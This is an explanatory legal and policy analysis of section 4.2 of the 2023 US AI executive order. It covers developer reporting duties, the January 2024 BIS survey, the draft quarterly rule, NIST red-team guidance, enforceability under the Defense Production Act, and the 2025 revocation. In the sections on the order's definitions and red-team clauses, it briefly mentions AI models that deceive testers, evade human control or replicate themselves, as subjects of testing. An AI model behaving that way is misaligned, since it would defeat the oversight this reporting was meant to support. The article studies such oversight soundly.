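# What the January 2025 revocation of the 2023 US AI executive order removed

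## What did the 2023 executive order require of AI developers?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. For just under fifteen months it was the main statement of US federal policy on AI. Most of it concerned the government's own work, but section 4.2 concerned the companies that train the largest AI models and those that rent out the computers for training them. The argument over how much the revocation reduced safety is mostly about that section.

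The White House's launch fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said the order contained "the most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from the risks of AI. Five months later, in the Congressional Research Service summary *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) noted that companies had to report only models trained with more computing than most models then in use had needed. They cited researchers who put the threshold above any model trained up to 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. The order was the broadest action the US government had taken on AI, but hardly any company yet had duties under its provisions on the most advanced models.

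These two descriptions are compatible. Biden gave federal agencies a broad range of instructions, but companies had to act only on those that an agency could, and did, turn into legal requirements.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, in most cases to the departments and agencies under him. It has legal effect only where it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him by statute (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). The president has no general power to make a private company hand over documents, so an order meant to reach companies directs an agency to use a power it already has under a statute. Without such a statute, the order directs the agency but does not bind companies. A company can challenge the agency's action in court, and judges can set it aside if it conflicts with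 the governing statute.

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a later president can normally revoke it by signing another, without consulting Congress or the courts. Richards gives the example of a rule about notices on union membership in the workplaces of federal contractors. George H. W. Bush ordered such notices in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Only Congress can stop this back-and-forth, by writing the policy into statute. It had not done so for AI. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, Congress was still considering what legislation to pass, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

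### The reports that developers owed

Very little of the 2023 order put duties on AI developers. Harris and Jaikaran counted more than 100 specific actions in it, for over 50 federal entities, across eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Agencies were to write guidelines, hire specialists, run pilot projects and study risks, among many other things.

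Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) ordered the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days, in accordance with the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

Clause (a)(i) was for companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". Commerce had to make them report to the federal government "on an ongoing basis" about:

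- their current and planned training of such models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find dangerous capabilities or flaws, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

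The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it did, on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities against many targets; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching the dangerous capability.

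The red-team clause required companies to report results from testing based on guidance by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that writes technical standards. NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce the guidance. Until NIST issued it, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model replicating or spreading itself.

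Read literally, the temporary clause did not require companies to run any tests, so a developer that had never tested its model for self-replication had no such results to send. Section 4.2 also did not let Commerce approve a model, delay it, or forbid its release. The timing was looser than press reports often suggested. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described a duty to share test results on AI systems "before they were released to the public", but the only phrase about timing in section 4.2 is "on an ongoing basis". Companies would often have reported on planned models before release, but only because reporting was continuous.

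Clause (a)(ii) required companies, other organizations and individuals that acquired, developed or possessed "a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report that fact, the cluster's location, and its total computing power. A cluster here is a large group of linked machines that can work on one training job. The requirement applied even if no one was using the cluster to train a risky model.

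### The Defense Production Act and its surveys

Paragraph (a) drew its legal force from section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This includes information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), Commerce's later proposal to put AI reporting on a regular schedule, quotes this text. Obama delegated the power to Commerce in a 2012 order, and Commerce passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls.

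Commerce justified applying this power to AI safety tests by arguing that makers of military aircraft, signal-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products and will want to use the most capable models. It said that a model that behaves unpredictably could cause fatal accidents in such products, and that one an adversary can disable or manipulate is no use to the military. It added that the government has to prepare the defense industry for hostile users of the same models. On this reasoning, a red-team result on biological weapons is information about the defense industrial base, much as a survey of foundries would be.

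The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually collects such information through industry surveys. According to the rules on its website, a survey is a questionnaire that gathers detailed data on one industrial sector or technology. BIS must first establish the survey's scope and purpose and check that the answers would not duplicate good data it already has. It then sends each recipient a letter stating the survey's purpose and deadline. Recipients must answer completely and adequately by that date, and a private non-disclosure agreement does not exempt them. Extensions generally run to no more than two weeks. BIS may grant exemptions, for instance to a firm less than a year old.

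If a recipient does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to compel compliance. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The same penalties apply to anyone who willfully discloses what companies have submitted. BIS treats every answer as confidential unless the head of the bureau determines that withholding it would harm the national defense, so the public would not routinely have seen the AI developers' reports.

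Surveys like this are routine. In a 2025 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that 28,000 respondents would each spend 8 to 14 hours on them. It typically asks about employment, supply chains, finances, research spending and the effect of export controls. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes one recent survey that was compulsory for organizations that support the design, production or distribution of microelectronics in the United States, because Commerce feared a flood of older-generation chips from China. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, BIS used the same kind of survey on companies that it had identified as developing or planning the largest AI models.

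The 2025 notice lists section 705 and two executive orders, neither of them Biden's AI order, as legal authority for BIS's ordinary surveys. BIS could survey industry both before October 2023 and after January 2025. Biden had added an instruction to use that power on AI developers, which Trump withdrew.

### The thresholds

The phrase "potential dual-use foundation model" is loose, and a company could hardly tell from the definition alone whether it had to report. Paragraph (b) was meant to supply a test that companies could apply. It required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them updated, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until Commerce did so, the order itself required reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros),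 or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

The interim test for hardware covered any set of machines in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that peak speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. A real run would take longer because clusters do not sustain their theoretical peak.

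The computing threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. Specialized models of proteins or genomes need far less computing than general chatbots, so a single threshold high enough to exempt most chatbots would have missed every specialized biological model.

### The provisions on cloud providers

In paragraphs (c) and (d), Biden instead directed Commerce to "propose regulations" within 90 days for US cloud computing providers ("infrastructure as a service" in the order). Providers would have to report to Commerce whenever a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to bar any foreign reseller of their services that did not pass on the same information. In the interim, a model was covered if it met both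 thresholds in paragraph (b), meaning its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a reportable cluster.

Paragraph (d) gave Commerce 180 days to propose a further rule requiring cloud providers to make foreign resellers verify their customers' identities. The resellers would have to record each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in.

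Paragraphs (c) and (d), on cloud providers' foreign customers, rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It gives the president economic powers during a declared national emergency, in this case the one Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. In paragraph (e), Biden authorized Commerce to issue rules and use all of his powers under the Act to carry out (c) and (d), but he set no deadline for finishing the rules. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that (c) and (d) "impose additional record-keeping and reporting requirements", although they imposed none until Commerce acted.

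A proposed rule is a draft that an agency publishes in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for public comment. It is not binding. The agency may then revise it and publish a final rule, which binds from the date it takes effect, or it may take no further action. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went through both stages with its own survey regulation. It published the draft, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), in March 2015, and set the final version to take effect 30 days after publication.

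The White House's January 2024 progress report, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), kept the distinction. It said developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" information, while the cloud proposal would apply "if finalized as proposed". Popular summaries often blurred this distinction. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) said the order "mandates" that large AI developers and cloud providers share their safety tests. That is a fair account of what Commerce had to demand from developers, but cloud providers faced only a forthcoming draft rule about their foreign customers.

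### From signature to revocation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order. |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends its mandatory survey to AI developers. |
| 28 January 2024 | The 90-day deadline for paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) falls. |
| 29 January 2024 | Commerce proposes the rule on cloud providers' foreign customers; the White House announces that agencies have completed all their 90-day tasks. |
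| 27 April 2024 | The 180-day deadline for the proposal on foreign resellers falls. |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS proposes a rule that would make developers report every quarter, with comments due by 11 October. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order. |

The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to revoke the order, arguing that it stifled innovation, as MeriTalk's *Trump ends Biden-era AI executive order* noted. Trump revoked it through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that this order also revoked a long list of Biden's other directives.

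## Which reporting duties were in force on the day it was revoked?

When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, Commerce had made only one known demand of AI developers under section 4.2, a mandatory survey that BIS sent out on 26 January 2024. A regulation that would have required developers to report every quarter was still a draft. Public comment on it had closed on 11 October 2024, but BIS had not issued a final version. No regulation therefore required a company to tell the government that it was about to train a model above the order's computing thresholds.

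### Why the thresholds did not bind companies by themselves

In sections 4.2(a) and 4.2(b), Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reporting, but did not directly order companies to report. Under paragraph (a), "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" companies to report. Paragraph (b) sets precise interim limits for models and clusters, and "the Secretary shall require compliance" for those above the limits until Commerce has set its own technical conditions.

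A company that finished a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden signed the order, would have broken no law by not reporting it, because Commerce had not yet asked any company for information. The DPA requires a company to provide information only when an official demands it from that company. The order's thresholds identified which companies Commerce should ask. Once BIS had asked, a company had to answer under the Act and the BIS survey regulations, whatever the order's own legal force.

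A federal paperwork rule, which BIS restated in its notice of 11 September 2024 in the Federal Register (2024), supports the same conclusion. Where the Paperwork Reduction Act applies, nobody has to respond to a government request for information, or can be penalized for ignoring it, unless the request displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS's industry surveys have such a number, but the text of an executive order, which is not a form that a company can fill in, does not.

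The order did not itself require companies to report. Biden could perhaps have written it that way, since the president holds the DPA power, but he did not, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat it as though he had. The bureau's press release of 9 September 2024, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, described its proposal as "a new mandatory reporting requirement", which would hardly have been new if the thresholds had already bound companies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, in the online AI policy archive AGORA, similarly classifies the order as a whole as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

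The duty was narrow even for a company that did receive a demand. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that Biden relied on Title VII of the DPA, which contains the power to gather information. He did not use Title I, which lets a president compel companies to do work for the government.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its survey only briefly in the September notice. It had sent the survey to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models" to collect the information that section 4.2(a) called for. The survey was mandatory, although the BIS press release two days earlier had called it a "pilot survey". "Pilot" most likely meant that BIS was trying out its questions on a few companies before it wrote a permanent rule.

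BIS chose which companies to survey, so a developer it had overlooked got no letter and had no duty to report, however large its model. Many owners of computing clusters also seem to have had no duty to report. BIS described the survey's recipients only as model developers, which apparently left out data-center operators with no model of their own, although Biden had wanted reports from them too.

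There was also a gap for biological models, which had a much lower threshold. BIS wrote in September 2024 that it would deal with them in "a separate survey" but gave no date.

Officials at the time made the duty sound broader. On the day BIS sent the survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford's Hoover Institution that companies would have to inform her department every time they trained a new large language model, and hand over the safety data. Three days later, on 29 January, the White House said developers "now must share" their test results, without explaining that the requirement took the form of a survey.

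Lawyers who followed the order closely could not tell exactly what had happened until the September notice. The law firm Mintz told clients in *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (1 February 2024) that there had been a "determination" under the DPA, and added in a footnote that nobody had yet released its text. After reading the September notice, Mayer Brown wrote in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) that the White House now appeared to have been referring to the survey.

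The January claim was true for the companies that had received the survey, and for the questions in it. Those companies had to share test results, and the law provided penalties if they refused. The claim was wrong, or at least premature, as a description of a standing duty on everyone who built a powerful model, because the rule that would have created that duty was not yet final.

It is less clear whether the recipients had to keep reporting after their first answer. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", and Raimondo's "every time" suggests the same. But BIS explained in the Federal Register that, under the new rule, companies that had completed the survey would have to report "any additions, updates, or changes to the information since the survey". If they had already owed such updates, BIS would probably have said so, and would have had less need of the rule. Neither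 the notice nor the press release reproduces the survey's questions or its cover letter, so the survey could have asked for updates. Still, it was probably a single demand, and a company that had answered it fully in 2024 probably owed nothing further under it by January 2025.

The White House still spoke of the duty in the present tense. In June, on a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said that the DPA authority "compels the companies to turn over" detailed safety information before they release their systems. His emphasis had changed by December, when he said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the administration had completed all of the order's tasks on time, and described its approach as one with "no AI regulation" (transcript in CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

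Both remarks make sense given what the order asked of Commerce. The order gave the department 90 days to start requiring reports, and a mandatory survey sent on day 88 arguably did that. The order set no deadline for turning the survey into a regulation, so the administration could count the task as finished while the lasting rule was still a draft.

### What is public about the answers

In the September notice, BIS wrote that it had collected information through the survey and referred to companies that had "already submitted complete information". It is unclear from that phrase whether every recipient had done so.

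The fullest official account of the answers, and the best evidence that section 4.2 produced anything, is a single sentence from about 30 October 2024. The Commerce Department said in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that the companies had notified it of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. So at least some developers gave the government results from dangerous-capability tests under legal compulsion.

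Almost everything else about the survey is unknown to the public:

- Commerce has not named the companies that received it, or said how many there were.
- It has not said whether any recipient refused, asked for an exemption or sent an incomplete answer.
- It has published no findings, even in summary, and has not said whether any answer led an agency to do something it would not otherwise have done.

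This is partly because DPA surveys are confidential. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the administration had no authority to make companies disclose such information to the public. But confidentiality protects the answers and does not obviously prevent an agency from giving the number of recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its reasons for its survey on older-generation chips, along with a set of questions and answers. The public learned the date of the AI survey and a description of its recipients from a background passage in a proposal seven months later.

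Without the findings, nobody outside the government can say how good the information was. The public record doesn't indicate whether the developers told BIS things they had told no one else or sent much the same material that they put in their public reports.

### The quarterly rule as BIS proposed it

The proposed rule would have required developers to report to BIS themselves, so BIS would no longer have had to find them. This was its main advance on the survey, because a newcomer unknown in Washington would have had the same duty as a famous laboratory.

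The draft applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization set up under US law, including its foreign branches. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centers. An "applicable activity" triggered the duty. This was either a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster, whose technical definition BIS had tightened slightly. Fine-tuning a model after its main training run also counted as training.

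As set out in the Federal Register, the procedure had these steps:

1. **Notice.** On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, the company emails BIS to report any applicable activity planned for the following six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
2. **Questions.** BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
3. **Corrections.** If a notice or an answer is incomplete, BIS says so and the company has 14 calendar days to send a revised version. This repeats until the submission is complete.
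4. **Clarification.** If BIS wants to know more about an answer, the company has seven calendar days, and may ask for longer.
5. **Follow-up.** A company with nothing new to report must still confirm this by email each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop, until it next has an applicable activity.

The notice itself would have contained little. Companies would have provided most of the information in their answers to BIS's questions. The draft specified only the topics of those questions, which were the three Biden had listed in the order and anything else bearing on the model's safety and reliability or on national security. BIS kept the right to go beyond those topics, and would have sent instructions on form and content only after a company gave notice. A developer reading the draft in September 2024 could work out when it would have to report, but not what BIS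 would ask.

The draft was also inconsistent about past activities. In the introduction, BIS wrote that companies would report activities from the quarter as well as those planned for the next six months, but the operative text on the contents of a notice mentions only planned activities. This hardly matters for a long run planned well ahead, which would appear in two successive notices because each quarterly notice covers the next six months. However, a run that a company planned and finished between two reporting dates might go unreported.

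BIS expected the rule to affect very few organizations. When the notice appeared, it estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. Although BIS had surveyed developers eight months earlier, it did not publicly confirm that even one company exceeded the thresholds. The figure of 15 is not the number of companies surveyed, since the survey also went to firms that were only planning such models.

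BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is a little over eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The questionnaire took far more time than an ordinary BIS survey, which takes 8 to 14 hours, but it was a small burden for a company that could afford a run of 10^26 operations. BIS thought the number of companies would grow as the technology spread, and that it might raise the thresholds to limit the growth.

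It asked in particular for comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it described as "extremely sensitive". The concern about storage was reasonable, since a government file on the security arrangements of every leading AI developer would be a target for spies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called the proposal "a good first step" but argued that a quarterly snapshot would have limited use without more context about the companies' safety and security protocols.

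The draft rule was still not final when Biden left office. In the week of the revocation, Trump signed another order on AI, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). In it he told three of his advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order, including the draft rule.

### Red-team guidance that was still a draft

The reports were supposed to be based on testing guidance that NIST had to produce by 26 July 2024. Buchanan said in June 2024 that the government would then "build our questions to the companies" on it. BIS's September notice mentions only the January 2024 survey, so it does not show whether BIS ever sent a second set of questions.

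The main document was still unfinished when Trump took office. On 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, NIST (2025) released the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025) and invited comments until 15 March. According to the official notice, which FR Tracker (2025) reproduces, the institute, then part of NIST, had revised the first draft in response to public comments and added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyber misuse. An agency reading red-team results would most want developers to test in similar ways on these subjects.

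Whether this counts as a missed deadline depends on how strictly one reads the order. In its anniversary statement, the Commerce Department listed among its completed tasks that NIST and the institute had "published voluntary frameworks" for managing the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models. But Biden had asked NIST to "establish" guidelines, and guidelines still open for comment are not yet established. On the stricter reading, the order's temporary clause on red-team results still applied in January 2025.

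That clause covered four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the influencing of real or virtual events, and self-replication. The third is unclear, but it seems to include a model that acts on the world through the programs it controls. The clause left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, deception, and the evasion of human control, all of which Biden had named in defining a dual-use foundation model. A developer that found its model had deceived its testers would not have had to report that result under the clause unless it also fell under one of the four subjects.

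BIS's proposed rule refers to "relevant AI red-team testing" without mentioning NIST, so the reporting duty would not have had to wait for the NIST guidance. The rule's introduction repeats the order's four subjects, but the open-ended topic of "safety and reliability" would have let BIS ask about deception too. But BIS could not give officials a way to compare two companies' results for the same danger until developers tested in the same way. Finishing the NIST guidance would not by itself have fixed this, because the guidance was voluntary.

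### One developer in January 2025

A hypothetical US developer decided in December 2024 to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It planned to begin training on 1 March 2025, finish in June, run red-team tests in the second half of July and release the model on 5 August. If BIS had already finalized its rule and always took a week to send its questions, the developer's calendar would have looked like this.

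| Date in 2025 | What the developer would have owed under the proposal |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Notice by email of the run, and of any other covered run or cluster planned up to 15 July |
| 21 February | Answers to the questions BIS sent on 22 January: training plans, security, control of the weights |
| 15 April | A second notice, looking ahead to 15 October, after which BIS may send more questions |
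| 15 July | A third notice |
| 21 August | Answers to the questions BIS sent on 22 July, including the July red-team results |

The government would have known about the run six weeks before it began. The survey could not have given that warning, because the company had not yet planned the run in early 2024. Yet the red-team results would not have been due until 16 days after the public could use the model, because BIS had tied its deadlines to the calendar and to its own questions, not to release. Buchanan's "before they release their systems" would have been true for some models and false for others, depending on the time of year a company finished its tests.

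A developer that moved quickly could have started a training run without giving any advance notice. If it had decided on the run on 20 January and begun on 1 February, its first notice would have been due on 15 April, more than ten weeks into training.

If the developer trained nothing else above the threshold after the third notice, it would have gone on sending quarterly confirmations until April 2027.

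BIS would have had to publish the final rule by mid-December for any of this to apply on 15 January 2025, assuming it took effect after 30 days, as the bureau's 2015 survey regulation did. That would have left about nine weeks after comments closed to address them and finish the text.

As far as the public record shows, the same developer had no legal duty to report its March run. If BIS had surveyed it in 2024, a complete answer met the only demand made of it, and a developer new to the field that had never received the survey had nothing to file. BIS could have required answers at any time by sending the developer a letter with questions. Otherwise, the government would have learned of the run only if the developer volunteered the information. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the AI Safety Institute examine their systems before release, on what Buchanan, speaking at CSIS,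 called "a 100 percent voluntary basis".

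## Could the reporting duty have been enforced in court?

Under section 705 of the DPA, BIS could take a company to court for refusing to answer its survey, and prosecutors could charge the company with a crime. The reporting duty was therefore enforceable against the companies that received the January 2024 survey, despite the common claim that it had no enforcement behind it. But BIS could not stop a company that answered every question from then releasing a dangerous model, which may be what people mean when they call the order toothless.

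Whether a judge would have sided with BIS is a harder question, because critics denied that the DPA covers AI safety reports at all.

### What BIS could do to a company that refused

Section 705, printed in full in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports, make people keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a person's books, premises or property. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims the same powers in 15 CFR part 702, reproduced in its *Industrial Base Surveys*. In principle, its officials could have gone to a developer's offices to see how it guarded its model weights, though nothing public suggests that they did.

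A developer that ignored both the survey and a subpoena could have faced a federal court order to hand over the documents. Disobeying that order would have been contempt of court, for which section 705 sets no maximum penalty. A vague answer would not have helped, because BIS treats totals as non-compliance when it has asked for specifics. Requesting an exemption would not have paused the deadline for responding.

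Congress raised the maximum fine for willful refusal from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992. The real maximum is probably higher, because 18 U.S.C. 3571, a general federal law on fines, allows up to $200,000 against an organization for a misdemeanor of this class unless the specific statute exempts the offense, and section 705 does not. Neither fine would be a significant expense for a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. But the executive who decided to refuse might worry about the prison term, and the company about mounting contempt fines.

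The quarterly reporting rule would have extended these penalties to developers that did not report a large run, even if BIS did not know about them. The draft had no penalty clause, and the existing clause in part 702 covers only people who have received a survey or another request. But section 705 itself penalizes willful failure to do anything that a regulation under it requires, which would have included sending the quarterly email.

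Trump's revocation probably did not excuse past refusals to report. Under section 706 of the DPA, the end of an authority or order issued under the Act does not defeat a prosecution for an offense committed while it was in force. A company that had willfully ignored the survey in 2024 would still have been liable in February 2025, whether or not the new administration chose to prosecute.

### Punishing silence and stopping a model

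Section 706 also lets the president ask a court for an injunction, but only against conduct that violates the DPA. Neither training nor releasing a dangerous model violates the DPA, so the president could not have used this power to halt one.

| What the company does | What the government could do under these sections |
|---|---|
| Ignores the survey or answers it inadequately | Subpoena, court order, contempt; prosecution if the refusal is willful |
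| Turns inspectors away | Ask a court for an injunction, since the subpoena procedure covers only testimony and documents |
| Trains a very large model without ever receiving a survey | Nothing, until BIS sends it a request |
| Reports that its model helps novices make biological weapons, then releases it | Nothing |

In the last case, the government could not easily have warned the public, because survey answers, even alarming results, stay confidential unless BIS finds that secrecy would harm the national defense.

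The confidentiality rule does not clearly prevent one agency from showing an answer to another. In 1953, Congress added a paragraph that, with some exceptions, expressly barred sharing information collected under wartime price controls with other federal agencies. Congress deleted that paragraph in 1992, and the remaining text does not mention other agencies. BIS usually runs its surveys at another agency's request, so it could probably have shared red-team results with the Department of Energy, for example.

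### The argument that the DPA did not reach AI safety

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority under the DPA. The case against the reporting duty has three premises:

1. Section 705 lets the president collect information only to carry out the DPA, which concerns the supply of goods and services for national defense.
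2. Reports on AI safety tests are not about that supply.
3. A standing duty to report every quarter is regulation, whereas the Act authorizes studies of industry.

The first premise is sound. Mehra, then a law student at Yale, concedes that section 705 is broad, since it covers whatever information the president finds "necessary or appropriate". But the information must serve the "enforcement or the administration" of the Act. She relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court case about an order that Clinton had based on a similarly broad procurement statute. She reads the case as requiring a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. But the court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so its remarks on the nexus carry less weight than she gives them. BIS did not dispute the premise. In its September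 2024 Federal Register notice, it quoted the Act's definition of national defense, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, and tried to show that AI reports fitted it.

The main dispute is over the second premise. Mehra argues that presidents have used the DPA for shortages of tangible goods, such as ventilators in the pandemic or minerals for weapons, and that AI is not in short supply. She puts AI revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after the order. She also says Biden justified the reports with "vague concerns" about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias.

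This last point is weak. The passages she quotes about fraud, discrimination and displaced workers come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, which contains the reporting duty, is about weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and models that escape human control, all of which are national security dangers by almost any definition.

Her argument about supply is stronger. BIS's main answer, that defense suppliers will build these models into their products, justifies asking about cybersecurity and some of the safety tests. BIS also said it needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate development. That is an ordinary question about industrial capacity, the kind Mehra thinks the Act is for, and it justifies asking about training plans and computing clusters.

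Neither argument explains very well why BIS should ask whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen. BIS justified that question by the need to prepare the defense industry for hostile users of AI, but this reasoning has no obvious limit. Enemies can also misuse fertilizer and delivery drones, and it would be surprising if the DPA let BIS demand regular safety reports from everyone who makes them. A judge could have upheld the questions about clusters and security and struck down some of those about dangerous capabilities.

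Mehra proposes that a president order AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and she thinks courts would probably defer to that order. It would require much of the same information as Biden's. This narrows the disagreement, because she objects partly to the reasons Biden gave, which a president can change, and partly to the power itself.

She also reads the Act more narrowly than Trump or Biden did. She thinks that Trump overstepped it in 2020, when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open, and that Biden did so in 2022 over baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to intervene in the economy, though he mainly criticizes subsidies.

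### Was quarterly reporting still a study?

Mehra says little about the third premise, beyond noting that the requirements seem designed to inform future regulation. The Act does not limit the president to industry studies, which weakens the objection that most people would not call a quarterly duty with no end date a study. Section 705 lets him obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and require "reports". Congress added the sentence about industry studies only in 2003, and wrote that the president's authority "includes" them.

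The history of BIS surveys helps the government on some points. When BIS published its survey regulation in the Federal Register (2015), it explained that it could question universities, nonprofits and suppliers several transactions removed from the product under study, and ask about research, customers and business strategy. An AI developer with no military contracts was therefore not an unusual recipient. But surveying the same companies every quarter and asking how their products might be misused were new.

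A company could have based better objections on two safeguards in section 705. First, the president may use the power only after an official has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The draft rule's scope was very loose, since BIS could have asked about anything bearing on a model's "safety and reliability". Second, the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute examine their models, so they could have argued that the government already had such data. Since 2015, BIS has maintained that it may ask for data that another agency holds if BIS itself cannot get them. That position would have been awkward to defend here because the institute and BIS both belonged to the Commerce Department.

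### What a court would probably have done

No court ruled on whether the reporting duty was enforceable, and no recipient of the survey appears to have sued. A lawsuit against the quarterly rule would have been premature, because the rule never got beyond a draft. A recipient that objected to the survey had little to gain from a public lawsuit over a confidential questionnaire.

The Supreme Court had made the government's position somewhat harder in June 2024. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, so BIS could no longer have won by showing merely that its view of "national defense" was reasonable. But the court also said that Congress may give an agency discretion, and that judges then check whether the agency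 has stayed within its limits. Section 705 expressly lets the President obtain what is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion". The decision would therefore have mattered most to whether safety reports serve the DPA at all, and much less to whether BIS needed a particular answer.

Mehra relies on a different rule, the major questions doctrine. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress said so clearly. She admits that she has no figure for the cost of compliance, and the burden that BIS estimated for the quarterly rule was tiny for a federal regulation. She has better evidence of political significance, since state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. She also notes that the doctrine applies less strongly when a president acts on national security.

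The government would probably have won a case about the January 2024 survey, at least on the questions about security, training plans and clusters. As LawAI notes, Biden used only the DPA's power to collect information, not its power to direct production. That would have helped the government, since a judge is more likely to accept a demand for answers than an order to build something. The quarterly rule would have been a closer case, especially if BIS had used its freedom to ask about almost anything.

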